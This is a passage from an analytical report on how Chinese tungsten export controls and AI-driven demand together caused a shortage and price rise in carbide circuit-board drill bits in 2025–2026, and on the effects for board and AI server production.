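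The timing suggests a link to the trade dispute with the United States. Mining Weekly's *China expands critical mineral export controls after US imposes tariffs* (2025) reported that China announced the licences as part of its response to an additional 10% US tariff that had just taken effect. CISTEC accuses China of using its dominance in minerals as an economic weapon, while SMM, a Chinese company, wrote that the tungsten controls were in line with international mechanisms. Both can be partly true, since a government can choose a real security measure because it also provides bargaining power.

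China's foreign ministry says the restrictions on Japan are meant to stop the country's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions, and that they apply only to military users and those who strengthen the military. Kyodo described the halted exports as a sign of continued economic pressure over Takaichi's remarks. Bloomberg reached a similar conclusion and added that China seemed to be limiting the damage to avoid a reaction from the United States.

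The export pattern gives some support to both sides. China stopped selling Japan molybdenum powder, which goes into missile parts, and almost stopped selling it antimonial lead, which goes into bullets. These cuts are consistent with a military motive. But China also cut off APT, even though Japan's main tungsten processors supply ordinary toolmakers. Exports of germanium and graphite, which also have military uses, hardly changed. A policy aimed only at weapons would be unlikely to produce this combination.

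Pressure on Japan is therefore the more convincing explanation for the halt in 2026, though not for the earlier fall in APT exports. This means supply could recover quickly if relations improved, because China would only have to start approving licences. Sumitomo Electric's chairman, Masayoshi Matsumoto, told Bloomberg in June that Japan would have to talk to the Chinese government if the situation continued. By then diplomatic contact had almost stopped. On 21 October, China was still defending the curbs, and Japanese officials had asked the United States to help persuade Beijing to ease them, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

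## How the shortage reached drill bit makers, and what caused it

Drill bits were already scarce in the autumn of 2025, before China stopped selling APT to Japan and before most of the rise in carbide prices. Demand from AI hardware best explains that early shortage. In 2026 the export controls made it worse by raising tungsten prices outside China and leaving Japanese makers of the finest drill blanks short of raw material.

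### The price of APT

In early 2025, APT cost about $340 per mtu, a unit containing 10 kg of tungsten oxide. Tungsten prices reached record highs in January 2026, which Reuters attributed to shrinking stocks, Chinese export controls and industrial demand, according to Wood Industry's *Tungsten Supply Tightness Raises Tooling Cost Risks*. By 28 February, ore, APT and tungsten powder had each risen by more than 400% since the start of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Tungsten prices have more than quadrupled in a year* (2026). A 400% rise would take APT from $340 to about $1,700 per mtu.

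The European price jumped again in April and stayed at about $3,000 or more all summer, according to SMM's *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026). In June, M Report put APT at around ten times its level at the beginning of 2025. On 9 October, APT delivered to Rotterdam cost $2,700 to $3,100. The average of $2,900 was $100 lower than a month earlier, according to SMM's *One Market, Two Prices*.

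Some outlets mistakenly give the APT price per metric ton instead of per mtu. China Money Network wrote in October that the price had risen from under $500 to over $3,000 "per metric ton". A tonne of APT contains about 88.5 mtu, so at $3,000 per mtu it costs roughly $265,000.

Very little APT is sold at the quoted price. SMM reported in October that spot trading in APT and tungsten oxide in Europe and the United States had been close to zero for three months. Most European smelters belong to groups that also make powder and cutting tools, and they supply those groups under long-term contracts. A blank maker with an old contract may therefore pay much less than $2,900, while one without a contract may be unable to find a seller.

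### The gap between Chinese and foreign prices

On 4 September, APT cost 595,000 yuan a tonne in China, or about $1,000 per mtu, a third of the European price. The two markets had begun to separate by late June, according to *Tungsten markets fragmenting as domestic Chinese APT market diverges from exports* (Cao and Patel-Campbell, 2026). In early November, the market research firm MetalMiner put Western tungsten prices at 3.74 times China's (AZoMining, *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds*, 2026). If APT still cost $2,900 per mtu in the West, the Chinese price would have been about $775.

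This gap is the best evidence of how the export controls affected the price, because mine cuts and rising demand should make tungsten more expensive everywhere, while export controls should make it cheaper in China.

The fivefold price rise up to February seems to have happened inside China too, and export controls cannot explain a rise there. Chinese prices then fell. The Ganzhou Tungsten Industry Association's reference price for APT dropped from 660,000 yuan a tonne in July to 606,000 in August, according to SMM's *Multiple Headwinds Suggest Sharp Tungsten Price Rally Unlikely in September* (2026). European prices stayed near their peak, so from about April something was keeping the Chinese and European markets apart.

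In September, the European price was about $2,000 above the Chinese one. The controls raised the European price by less than that, because they also pushed the Chinese price down. If exporters could sell freely, Chinese tungsten would flow abroad until the two prices nearly met, somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000. MetalMiner also blames US supply-chain policies for splitting the market, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China’s* (2026).

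SMM instead attributes the high European price mainly to a lack of smelters outside China. In October, a miner could expect about $738 per mtu for ore sold to China and about $2,320 from a European or American smelter. But only three or four smelters outside China can process the ore, and long-term contracts had almost filled their capacity, so many miners could not get the higher price.

In China, by contrast, smelters were cutting output because ore was expensive relative to the price they could get for APT. SMM's *Chinese tungsten market sees broad-based decline amid weak supply and demand* (2026) gives average mid-September prices of 409,500 yuan a tonne for ore concentrate and 590,000 for APT. Even with no processing losses, the concentrate needed for one tonne of APT would cost about 557,000 yuan, or 94% of the selling price.

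So smelters in China were underused while those in the West were full. I think this smelting bottleneck is how the export controls take effect, rather than a competing explanation for the shortage. If Chinese smelters could sell APT abroad freely, the lack of spare capacity in the West would matter much less.

### Price rises for carbide rods and tools

Andreas Lackner of the Austrian-owned toolmaker Ceratizit says in EMSNow's *Warning sign for the aerospace industry* that APT prices indicate the state of the raw materials market, and that a sharp rise reaches carbide tools "with a delay". Some of the delay occurs because toolmakers are still using older stock. The Japanese company Nissin Tool was planning its first price increase in about four years because the tungsten it had bought cheaply was running out, according to M Report.

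Carbide rod cost 79% more at the start of February 2026 than a year earlier, according to Online Supply (2026), a Canadian tool seller. Most of that increase came in January, when the price rose by 38%. At the end of December, rod cost only about 30% more than in early 2025. These figures are rough because they come from a shop explaining its prices to customers.

The Japanese toolmakers announced their largest price increases in the summer. *三菱刀片最高涨85%！日本巨头断钨警报拉响* (中金在线, 2026), an article promoting the shares of a Chinese competitor, reports the increases by Mitsubishi Materials and Sumitomo Electric. Mitsubishi's took effect on 1 July.

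| Product | Price rise | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Materials, carbide drills and end mills | 32–41% | 中金在线 |
| Mitsubishi Materials, inserts (replaceable cutting tips) | 50–85% | 中金在线 |
| Sumitomo Electric, cutting tools | Up to 60% | 中金在线 |
| Dijet, some cutting tools | Up to 60% | M Report |
| Carbide tools and wear parts generally | 10–15%, sometimes with surcharges of 60–80% | EMSNow |
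| Circuit-board drill bits in China | 10–20%, some over 30% | Cailianshe |

Every row except the last covers tools for general metalworking, which contain far more carbide than a circuit-board bit. If a company raised its prices more than once, its total increase was larger than the percentage shown.

### The cost of the tungsten in one bit

A bit made entirely of carbide starts as a rod 3.175 mm wide and 38.1 mm long, which has a volume of 0.302 cm³. Carbide with 8% cobalt weighs about 14.6 g per cm³, so the rod weighs 4.4 g. Tungsten carbide makes up 92% of that weight and is itself 93.9% tungsten, which gives 3.8 g of tungsten. Since one mtu contains 7.93 kg of tungsten, the cost is:

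cost = kilograms of tungsten in the bit × APT price per mtu ÷ 7.93

Most bits have a steel shank and only a small piece of carbide. The piece assumed earlier, 1.5 mm wide and 10 mm long, contains 0.22 g of tungsten.

| APT price per mtu | Tungsten in a solid carbide bit | Tungsten in a bit with a steel shank |
|---|---|---|
| $340 (early 2025) | $0.16 | $0.01 |
| $1,000 (China, September 2026) | $0.48 | $0.03 |
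| $3,000 (Europe, September 2026) | $1.44 | $0.08 |

These figures exclude the cost of turning APT into a rod. SMM gives an October export price of $185 to $190 per kg for Chinese "tungsten bar", which appears to mean carbide rod. At $187.50 per kg, the carbide would cost $0.83 for a solid bit and $0.05 for one with a steel shank. Both fall between the Chinese and European figures in the table. The thin, fine-grained rod used for the smallest bits probably costs much more per kilogram.

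A European toolmaker could buy finished Chinese rod for about 40% less than the raw material for making its own. A kilogram of the rod contains about 0.86 kg of tungsten, which would cost about $316 as APT in Rotterdam. China does not normally require a licence to export sintered rods, so toolmakers abroad could legally avoid the APT shortage by buying them, provided ordinary rod was good enough. SMM reports that finished Chinese products were taking business from small and medium-sized plants abroad.

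For a bit with a steel shank, the tungsten now costs about 7 cents more at European prices and 2 cents more at Chinese ones, or roughly 30% and 7% of the bit's average selling price. That average is about 1.7 yuan ($0.25), calculated by dividing 2025 sales of about 6 billion yuan by the 3.53 billion bits that Debon Securities estimated customers needed.

At European prices, the tungsten in a solid carbide bit costs $1.28 more, and that increase alone is about five times the average selling price of a bit in 2025. Manufacturers still making these bits from European APT would have to raise their prices severalfold or switch to steel shanks.

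### The rumour that Sumitomo would stop supplying blanks

In the early summer of 2026, a rumour spread in China that Sumitomo would stop supplying drill blanks in July. It was plausible because Cailianshe had reported on 17 May that a shortage of carbide rod might hold back the expansion of bit production, and that people in the industry expected supplies to stay tight for two years.

Cailianshe questioned bit makers and blank makers and published its findings on 1 July. Several people at bit makers said foreign suppliers were no longer accepting new orders and were still filling some old ones, but late or in smaller quantities. These people said that "completely stopped" was inaccurate, but that output had been cut.

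Bit makers responded by saving their imported high-end blanks for the finest bits. One leading maker was already negotiating a price increase with its customers.

When suppliers refuse new orders, bit makers in a fast-growing market can run well short of blanks even if every old order arrives. Suppose a bit maker receives the same number of blanks as last year while demand for its bits grows by 43%, the annual rate Debon forecasts. After one year, it would have blanks for only 70% of the bits its customers want.

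### Whether drill bit prices multiplied

Cailianshe's July figure of 10% to 20% described only recent increases, which may explain much of the gap between it and the November claim that bit prices had multiplied. Prices had already risen before then. In February, Topoint was planning its second round of increases, which would extend from uncoated bits to high-end ones, according to Wang and Kuo. Five successive rises of 15% double a price, and three of 30% more than double it. Cailianshe's source expected further rises if the shortage grew in the second half of the year.

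The two reports may also describe different bits or different buyers. A factory that switches from ordinary bits to coated ones pays three to five times as much, even if no maker raises its prices. Material costs rose far more for solid carbide bits made outside China than for bits with steel shanks. Cailianshe's source said each maker charges its customers different prices, so a new customer with an urgent order might pay much more than a regular one.

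Drill bit prices are unlikely to have doubled generally before July. Revenue at Dtech, also called Dingtai Hi-Tech, was 2.15 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dingtai Hi-Tech (301377.SZ) announced its first-half results* (2026). If its prices had doubled, its sales volume would have grown by only about 7%, yet the company had been expanding production quickly. Prices could have risen much faster between July and November, but the cost of tungsten would not explain such a rise for ordinary bits with steel shanks, because Chinese tungsten became cheaper over those months and the European price hardly moved.

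### The shortage before tungsten became expensive

Topoint had been struggling to keep up with demand since at least August 2025, judging by the headlines in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Topoint*. On 22 October, its general manager, 林若萍, said the gap in drill bit supply had still not eased, according to 張欽發 (2025) of the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The company was increasing its capacity from 31 million to 35 million bits a month and expected to finish by January. On 10 November, it forecast that strong demand would keep bits scarce through 2026, as Wang and Chen reported.

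China's exports of APT to Japan stopped in January 2026, so the halt cannot have caused a shortage that Topoint was already describing in October 2025. The earlier licensing rules might have contributed, because they took effect in February 2025 and Japan's imports fell that year. But a manufacturer short of carbide would have had good reason to tell its investors, and Topoint talked about customers' orders instead.

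Topoint was using more than 90% of its capacity in March 2026, DIGITIMES reported. If a lack of carbide had been limiting its production, some of its grinding machines should have been idle, so the main limit that month was probably the number of machines. Topoint is only one company, though, and may have had a better supply of blanks than its competitors.

Dtech's profits also suggest that expensive tungsten was not the only reason for high drill bit prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 53% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the broker's note *鼎泰高科 (301377)* (2026). That was 15 percentage points higher than a year earlier, even though tungsten had become several times more expensive.

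If a company raises its price only by as much as its costs rise, its profit margin falls. Suppose a bit costs 1.05 yuan to make and sells for 1.70, a margin of 38%. If the cost and the price both rise by 0.20 yuan, the maker still earns 0.65 yuan per bit, but the margin drops to 34%.

The broker attributes Dtech's higher margin to larger production volumes and a greater share of high-end bits. Tungsten bought before the price rise may also have helped, but it can't explain much of the later increase in margin, because Dtech usually holds less than three months' stock of metal. Net profit rose from 32% of revenue in the first quarter to about 37% in the second, a figure calculated by subtracting first-quarter results from Zhitong Finance's half-year totals.

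These profits make it unlikely that raw material costs were the main reason customers paid more. But they do not rule out the export controls as a cause of the scarcity, because a company that can still get blanks can charge more when its competitors run short.

### What the export controls added

Price and output together can help distinguish the causes. Growing demand leads producers to raise both prices and output, while a shortage of raw material raises prices but reduces output.

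Drill bits as a whole fit the first pattern, since Topoint and Dtech were both expanding, but the finest Japanese blanks fit the second. Sumitomo and Mitsubishi repeatedly raised prices in 2026 while delivering less, and Cailianshe attributes the smaller deliveries to limited supplies of raw material. The timing also fits the halt in exports to Japan, since blank makers could have relied on stocks and existing contracts for a few months after January before turning away new orders in the summer.

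This evidence would be stronger if the Japanese firms had published their output. They may have turned away some new orders simply because they already had too many, or used scarce powder for more profitable tools. The shortage did not affect every toolmaker in Japan equally. The Japanese branch of Iscar, an Israeli toolmaker, said its tungsten supply was stable, according to M Report.

AI demand probably had little effect on the price of tungsten. Circuit-board bits use less than 1% of the tungsten mined worldwide, and the wider market was weak in September. According to SMM, toolmakers were buying little, and Chinese carbide companies were still using up material they had bought at higher prices. The AI boom and the export controls were separate pressures, but both most affected the same product, the fine-grained blanks used to make long, thin bits.

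### Hoarding

Because board factories were hoarding bits by July, their orders exceeded the number they were actually using.

Even a small increase in stocks would have a large effect on orders. The world uses about 290 million bits a month at the 2025 rate. If every board factory decided to keep one extra month's supply, the extra bits would equal more than eight months of Topoint's output at its new capacity of 35 million a month. Building up that stock over three months would raise orders by a third, even if the factories drilled no more holes. Orders would fall back just as suddenly once the factories had enough.

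Rumours like the one about Sumitomo encourage stockpiling, which can turn a feared shortage into a real one. Some customers also invested in a supplier. In May, Topoint approved a sale of up to NT$600 million of convertible bonds (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and brought in large board makers as strategic investors, according to DIGITIMES. Such an investment may help a board maker secure its supply, but it can leave fewer bits for everyone else.

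Companies also stockpiled tungsten. SMM reports that some small and medium-sized miners built up stocks of expensive ore in Southeast Asia and Africa during the price surge. Ceratizit's parent company, the Plansee Group, says that the defence industry was building strategic reserves. Stockpiling may explain part of the fivefold price rise up to February. It would also help explain why Chinese prices fell so far afterwards, because companies could stop buying and use their stocks.

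### Mine output

Lower mine output probably contributed to the first phase of the price rise, when Chinese buyers also paid more. According to Plansee, China has been a net importer of tungsten since 2025 because mines were closing and domestic consumption was growing. Foreign buyers might therefore have received less Chinese tungsten even if China had not required export licences.

Mine supply is a poor explanation for tungsten prices in late 2026. In August, safety inspections and the flood season reduced output at some Chinese mines, and traders heard rumours that the year's second mining quota was smaller than the first, according to SMM. Yet the price of Chinese APT fell 2% that month, and the price of ore concentrate then fell from 417,500 yuan a tonne on 28 August to 357,000 on 9 October. A worsening ore shortage should have raised both prices.

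### How much each cause contributed

The published figures are not detailed enough to calculate exactly how much each cause contributed to the shortage. Blank makers do not report how much powder they lack, and drill makers do not separate orders for immediate use from orders for stock. There is also no public price series for each type of bit.

Even without the export controls, Topoint would have had too few machines in March 2026, and coated bits for AI boards would have been scarce. If there had been no AI boom, the controls would still have made carbide more expensive outside China, but Chinese rod and spare drilling capacity would probably have kept ordinary bits available. The thinnest bits are harder to judge. They depend on a few Japanese blank makers that were cutting deliveries, so the controls might have caused a shortage of them even with much slower growth in AI.

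## Effects on the production of AI chips and servers

As of early December 2026, no maker of circuit boards, chip substrates or AI servers appears to have said publicly that it stopped a production line for lack of drill bits. Nvidia and large board and substrate makers such as Unimicron in Taiwan, Ibiden in Japan and Victory Giant in China do not seem to have blamed late deliveries on bits either. This is only weak evidence that bits have not caused stoppages or delays, since few companies would want to tell customers that they cannot get a tool costing a few yuan. Buyers face very long waits for boards, but suppliers attribute these mainly to AI demand and shortages of other materials.

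### Stoppages, delays and warnings

The clearest case of lost output is the toolmaker in Nagano that could buy only 30% of its usual tungsten, but it makes general industrial drills. Japanese makers of drill blanks, whose work is closer to AI hardware, delivered late and turned away new orders in the summer of 2026. This delayed bit makers, but nobody has shown that it delayed a particular board. Wang and Chen reported that Topoint forecast a drill shortage lasting through 2026, but this was only a warning.

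Delays in circuit-board deliveries are better documented. In June, *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (Wang, 2026) described shortages spreading from advanced chips and packaging to boards, memory and small components such as capacitors. In July, Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026) reported that Chinese delivery dates had slipped as far as 2028. In an interview for the article, Didrik Bech, a board member of the circuit-board supplier Confidee, called demand for materials unprecedented.

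By late October, some lead times had reached 30 months and some order books were full until 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*, which draws on a Nikkei Asia report. An unnamed executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei that the company was struggling to get enough boards even though PC shipments might fall again in 2027. The article also mentions a twelvefold rise in material costs, which probably applies only to certain materials in a board.

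These lead times come from different suppliers and products, so they do not form a series. They also do not show that factories are making fewer boards. A lead time is roughly the backlog of orders divided by the rate of output:

lead time = unfilled orders ÷ boards made per month

For lead times to go from 20 weeks to 30 months, the backlog would have to become six and a half times as large, even if output stayed the same. Customers who place the same order with two suppliers, intending to cancel one, make the backlog look larger than it is. Prismark's forecast that board sales will grow by 12.5% in 2026 suggests the industry is producing more, though higher prices account for some of the growth.

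The disputed delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack also involves circuit boards, but trouble with its thick backplanes is a different problem from a shortage of drill bits.

Disruption has been reported more directly for another Chinese export control, on germanium. *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026) reported on 1 December that companies making laser equipment for chip factories could not get enough parts containing germanium, which disrupted their production and kept them from finishing machines on time. For tungsten, the published evidence links the metal to drill blanks and the blanks to drill bits, but does not link the bits to disrupted production of AI chips or servers.

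### What drill bits add to the cost of a board

World sales of circuit-board drill bits in 2025 were $747 million according to LP Information's *Global PCB Drills Market Growth 2024 2030*, or 6 billion yuan (about $880 million) according to 中财网. Prismark's forecast implies that board makers sold about $85 billion of boards that year, so they spent between 0.9% and 1.0% of their revenue on bits. If their costs are 80% of revenue, bits make up 1.1% to 1.3% of costs.

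If the price of bits doubled, the cost of making an average board would therefore rise by about 1% of its selling price, and if the price tripled, by about 2%. This can still hurt a maker of simple boards. A company that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit would lose a fifth of that profit if bit prices doubled and it could not raise its own prices.

The share must be higher for AI boards, because they use up many more bits. Frost & Sullivan estimated sales of boards for all types of server at $11.1 billion in 2024 and expected them to grow by 11% a year, which gives about $13.7 billion in 2026. The brokers' forecast of 1.93 billion yuan ($285 million) of bits for AI servers would be 2% of that. The share for AI server boards alone must be higher, because they account for only part of those sales. But the market has probably grown faster than Frost & Sullivan expected, which would lower the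 share, so a few percent is a reasonable guess.

Drill bits are a tiny part of an AI server's cost. Dividing the same forecast by the 3.1 million AI servers that brokers expect in 2026 gives about $90 of bits per server.

| | Cost of bits at 2026 forecast prices | Extra cost if prices double | Extra cost if prices triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average AI server | $90 | $90 | $180 |
| Share of a $100,000 server | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.18% |

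Many AI servers cost several times $100,000, so drill bits account for an even smaller share of their price. Expensive drill bits therefore cannot explain a noticeable rise in AI server prices, and no buyer would cancel an order because of them. Drill bits can affect AI production only if factories cannot get enough of them.

### How a cheap tool can hold up a production line

A factory has to drill the holes in a pressed panel before it can plate the vias. If it runs out of drill bits, it cannot finish the panel until more arrive, however much laminate and copper the panel contains.

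Suppose a factory makes 1,000 AI boards a day and uses 160 bits on each, as in the earlier worked example. It needs 160,000 bits a day, which cost about $56,000 at the forecast average of 2.4 yuan each. If a fifth of the bits don't arrive, the factory can drill only 800 boards. The missing 32,000 bits would have cost about $11,000. If each board sells for $300 more than its materials cost, the factory loses $60,000 a day.

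The factory would therefore gain by paying up to $1.88 extra for each missing bit, more than five times the usual price. Board makers hardly reduce their use of bits when the price rises, so a small shortage can raise the price a lot, especially for urgent orders. This makes the prices paid for urgent orders a poor measure of how many bits are missing.

Using worn bits for longer is risky. Each backplane in Nvidia's planned NVL576 racks would be worth at least $29,000, tens of thousands of times as much as a drill bit, and a bit that snaps in the last hole could ruin the board.

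### How stocks and substitutes reduce the risk

A stock of bits lasts much longer in a partial shortage than in a complete one. The time before it runs out is:

t = S ÷ (1 − r)

S is the number of days the stock would last with no deliveries, and r is the fraction of usual deliveries that still arrive. A factory with 30 days of stock could keep drilling at full speed for 150 days if it received 80% of its usual deliveries. If deliveries fell to 30% of the usual level, as the Nagano company's tungsten purchases did, it would run out in 43 days.

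Stocks can delay stoppages for months, so the lack of reported stoppages during the summer does not rule out a shortage. If a factory with 30 days of stock began receiving 20% fewer bits than it used on 1 July, it would run short only at the end of November. Bit makers also had stocks of carbide, which would delay the effect further.

The total number of bits in stock matters less than their size and type. Spare 0.4 mm bits can't be used for 0.2 mm holes, because the board's design leaves no room for wider holes. Stocks are also uneven, since large board makers can hoard bits that small ones then cannot buy. The first factory to run out may therefore be a small one whose shortage goes unreported.

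Circuit board factories cannot switch quickly to another bit maker. A factory short of thin coated bits would probably save them for its most profitable boards, which now include those for AI servers. AI server production could then continue almost normally while customers for other complex boards waited longer.

PC makers are complaining about board supplies while Nvidia reports that its Vera Rubin platform is in full production. The PC makers' trouble probably has more to do with laminates and factory capacity than with a shortage of drill bits, because most PC boards use ordinary bits, which are less scarce than the finest ones.

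### Laminates and low-expansion glass cloth

Two circuit board suppliers, STARTEAM GLOBAL and Würth Elektronik, point to laminates as a bottleneck. They found that AI data centres were taking up much of the supply of high-grade laminate, according to Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026). That left laminate makers with less capacity for industrial and automotive customers. Both suppliers have a commercial reason to blame materials for long waits, but they also buy drill bits and could have blamed those instead.

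Laminate also accounts for much more of a board's cost than drill bits do, so a doubling of its price would affect customers much more than a doubling of bit prices.

Chip substrates have a further problem with glass cloth, because ordinary board laminate expands more than silicon when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and ordinary laminate by about 15 millionths. If a factory heats a package by 200°C to melt its solder, 50 mm of silicon grows by 0.03 mm and 50 mm of laminate by 0.15 mm. The contacts at each edge end up 0.06 mm out of line, which is more than half the distance between contacts spaced 0.1 mm apart. The package also warps as it cools.

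Substrate makers reduce the mismatch with a glass cloth that expands about half as much as ordinary glass. Nitto Boseki, a Japanese company, makes most of it, and buyers began to report shortages in 2025 as AI packages grew larger. This cloth differs from the quartz cloth that reduces signal loss in M9 boards.

A shortage of either this cloth or thin drill bits would delay production of the substrate's core, so late substrates are not evidence of a drill bit shortage unless the manufacturer says what was missing.

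### Insulating film for chip substrates

The outer layers of an advanced substrate consist largely of an insulating film called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has more than 95% of the market. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had told customers in mainland China to expect less film. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs.

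If Ajinomoto supplies at least 95% of the film used in mainland China, a 30% cut removes more than a quarter of the supply there. Nobody has published a comparable figure for drill bits. Chinese companies are trying to get their own films approved, but substrate makers must test a new film as carefully as board factories test a new drill bit.

Ajinomoto's cut in film supplies to China followed Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports. The cut may be retaliation, but the timing alone does not prove it, and Ajinomoto could also be prioritizing customers elsewhere while film is scarce. In AI hardware, the cut would mainly affect Chinese substrate makers. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron's factories in Taiwan might even receive more film.

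### Tungsten hexafluoride

The tungsten controls threaten chip factories more directly through tungsten hexafluoride (WF6), the gas used to deposit tungsten inside chips. In June 2026, Ma relayed a report by the South Korean outlet The Elec that two Japanese producers, Central Glass and a company Ma calls Showa Denko Kanto (probably Kanto Denka Kogyo), planned to suspend production in July because their stocks were running down. They had warned customers including Samsung Electronics and the South Korean chipmaker DB HiTek of possible disruption.

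The price of the gas had already tripled in a year, to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) per kg in China. The brokerage Citic Securities estimated that tungsten powder made up more than 60% of the gas's production cost.

A rough calculation shows why Japanese producers would struggle. WF6 is about 62% tungsten by weight. At the European APT price of $3,000 per mtu, tungsten costs $378 per kg, so the tungsten in a kilogram of WF6 costs about $234. That is 93% of the Chinese selling price of the gas, before the cost of fluorine, energy or purification. At the Chinese APT price in July, the same tungsten would cost only about $85. Long-term contracts may have given the Japanese companies cheaper tungsten, and they may sell their gas for more than the Chinese price, but a producer without such contracts could lose money on every kilogram.

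Bazilian and colleagues found that the gas was still available, in an article that the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines summarised on 13 July. This is consistent with The Elec's report of a plan to stop in July, because less than two weeks of the month had passed and chip factories could use their stocks or buy from producers in other countries.

The July finding therefore rules out an immediate collapse in supply, but a chip factory that relied heavily on a Japanese producer could still run short after using up its stocks, because a new supply of WF6 takes so long to approve. The evidence for WF6 is similar to that for drill bits. It consists of a large price rise and a warning of halted production, with no confirmed stoppage at a chip factory.

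### Who is most exposed

Japan is the most exposed in the early stages of production. In April 2026, its imports of all tungsten from China were 50% below the 2025 monthly average, Ma writes, citing Nikkei Asia. That figure covers only one month, but it gives a better idea of the total loss than the complete halt in APT shipments.

Large Japanese companies can pass on much of the cost. In June, Mitsubishi Materials more than tripled its prices for tungsten powder and other semi-finished materials, as 박 reported. The smaller toolmakers that buy such materials have less bargaining power, and some have started offering products with less tungsten. Makers of thin circuit-board bits can hardly do the same, because the bits need carbide for stiffness.

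Substrate makers and factories making dense AI boards are probably the bit users most exposed to the shortage, because they need the thinnest bits. Most of these factories are in East Asia, including China. Chinese board makers benefit from being close to Dtech and Jinzhou, but those two companies' finest bits also depend on Japanese blanks.

The United States and Europe each make only a few percent of the world's circuit boards, so the shortage mainly affects their companies as buyers. European manufacturers of cars and industrial equipment are in a weak position because they buy smaller quantities of less profitable boards than AI companies do. A 2028 delivery date for a single inexpensive board could delay a whole machine.

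### Who gains

Chinese bit makers benefit most clearly, because they can buy tungsten more cheaply than foreign competitors and can normally export finished bits without a licence.

Dtech has gained most visibly. At the end of June its market value was $35.7 billion, and it was raising $612 million through a share sale in Hong Kong, according to Caproasia's *Guangdong Dtech Technology*. That is about 40 times worldwide spending on circuit-board bits in 2025. Dtech sells other products too, but investors are clearly paying for many years of rapid growth. They could lose heavily if board factories stop hoarding bits or learn to use fewer.

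Dtech's share price roughly quadrupled in the second half of 2025, before China stopped selling APT to Japan, so investors were betting on AI demand well before they could have been betting on that halt. The price had risen by 1,432% (to 15.3 times its starting level) in the twelve months to the end of June 2026, but by only 285.5% (to 3.9 times) since the start of 2026.

Some companies outside China are also benefiting. Wang (2026) reported in *Advanced PCB drilling faces growing demand from AI and high-speed applications* that Topoint was expanding in Taiwan and China in October, and was promoting tools for ABF substrates, quartz cloth and PTFE. Kuo reported that Tongtai, a Taiwanese maker of drilling machines, was advertising an unmanned drilling station for AI server boards and substrates.

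It is less clear whether Japanese blank makers have gained, because they can charge more but have less to sell. If a company raised its prices by 40% and delivered 30% less, its revenue would fall by 2%.

The Chinese bit makers' advantage is weakest in their most profitable products. If Japanese companies cut deliveries of the finest blanks to China by 30%, as Ajinomoto reportedly did with its film, Dtech and Jinzhou would have to make fewer of the bits that AI boards need most.

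## Making drill bits last longer and drilling without them

A board factory that cannot buy more drill bits can try to drill more holes with each one. The tungsten this saves is easiest to compare per hole:

tungsten per hole = tungsten in the bit ÷ holes the bit drills in its lifetime

A steel-shank bit containing 0.22 g of tungsten uses 0.11 mg of it per hole if the bit lasts 2,000 holes, and 0.88 mg if it lasts only 250, as in the newest AI boards.

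### Regrinding worn bits

Most of the damage to a worn bit is at its tip. Regrinding, also called repointing, removes a little carbide there and restores the sharp edges. If each regrind restored 80% of a new bit's life, two regrinds would make a bit last 2.6 times as long and cut the tungsten used per hole by 62%. Regrinding would save money as long as each regrind cost less than 80% of the price of a new bit.

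The outer corners wear inwards too, and grinding the tip does not restore the lost width. Union Tool warns that this wear accumulates if a factory regrinds a bit too many times, and the holes become too narrow. Each regrind also shortens the flutes, which must stay longer than the hole is deep, and a bit made for a 4 mm board has little length to spare.

Coated bits are harder to reuse because grinding strips the coating from the cutting faces. Regrinding therefore works best for ordinary bits used in thinner boards, which are not the bits in shortest supply. Factories that already regrind these ordinary bits have little more to gain.

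### Steel shanks

Using a steel shank instead of solid carbide cuts a bit's tungsten content by 94%, from about 3.8 g to 0.22 g. Most makers have already switched, but if solid bits still made up a tenth of the 3.53 billion bits that customers needed in 2025, converting them would save about 1,260 tonnes of tungsten a year. That is more than the 780 tonnes the whole market would need if every bit had a steel shank.

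Toolmakers could also make the carbide part thinner. To make a 0.2 mm bit from a rod 1.5 mm wide, they grind away about 98% of the carbide along the fluted section. A thinner rod would waste less, but it is harder to extrude without defects and to join to the shank. Steel shanks don't ease the shortage of the finest blanks, because the cutting end still needs the same fine-grained carbide.

### Hard carbon coatings

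A thin film harder than glass keeps the fibres from rubbing away the bit's cobalt. A smooth film also reduces friction, so the hole stays cooler and less resin sticks in the flutes.

Many thin bits are coated with diamond-like carbon, in which some atoms bond as they do in diamond and others as they do in graphite. One way to make the hardest type is to strike an electric arc on a block of graphite in a vacuum. The arc releases charged carbon atoms, and a negative voltage on the bits pulls them in fast enough to form a dense layer.

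The arc also throws off lumps of graphite, which would leave the cutting edge rough. Magnets can steer the charged atoms around a bend while the lumps fly straight into the wall. 今日热点网's *PCB微钻镀膜需求升温，振华MFA0605硬质涂层镀膜设备向高精密加工场景推进* (2026), a promotional article for a machine that filters out such particles, claims an average film hardness of 63 gigapascals (GPa), compared with typically around 20 GPa for cemented carbide.

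This process runs at a fairly low temperature and does not require removing cobalt from the bit, so the bit keeps its strength, which is a major advantage over diamond for very thin bits. But the film is softer than diamond and usually thinner, so it wears through sooner.

Topoint coats its bits for chip substrates with diamond-like carbon. *AI浪潮引爆「缺針潮」！PCB與ABF載板需求狂飆 尖點6月營收創歷史新高 凱崴緊追創近20年新高紀錄* (2026), in the Taiwanese investment weekly 理財周刊, reports that the coating greatly extends drill life but gives no figure. It also reports that coated products made up more than half of Topoint's product mix by July. According to DIGITIMES, the company's target was for coated products to make up 55% of sales in 2026, and 鉅亨網 reported in August that it had reached its coated-bit target early.

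### Diamond coatings

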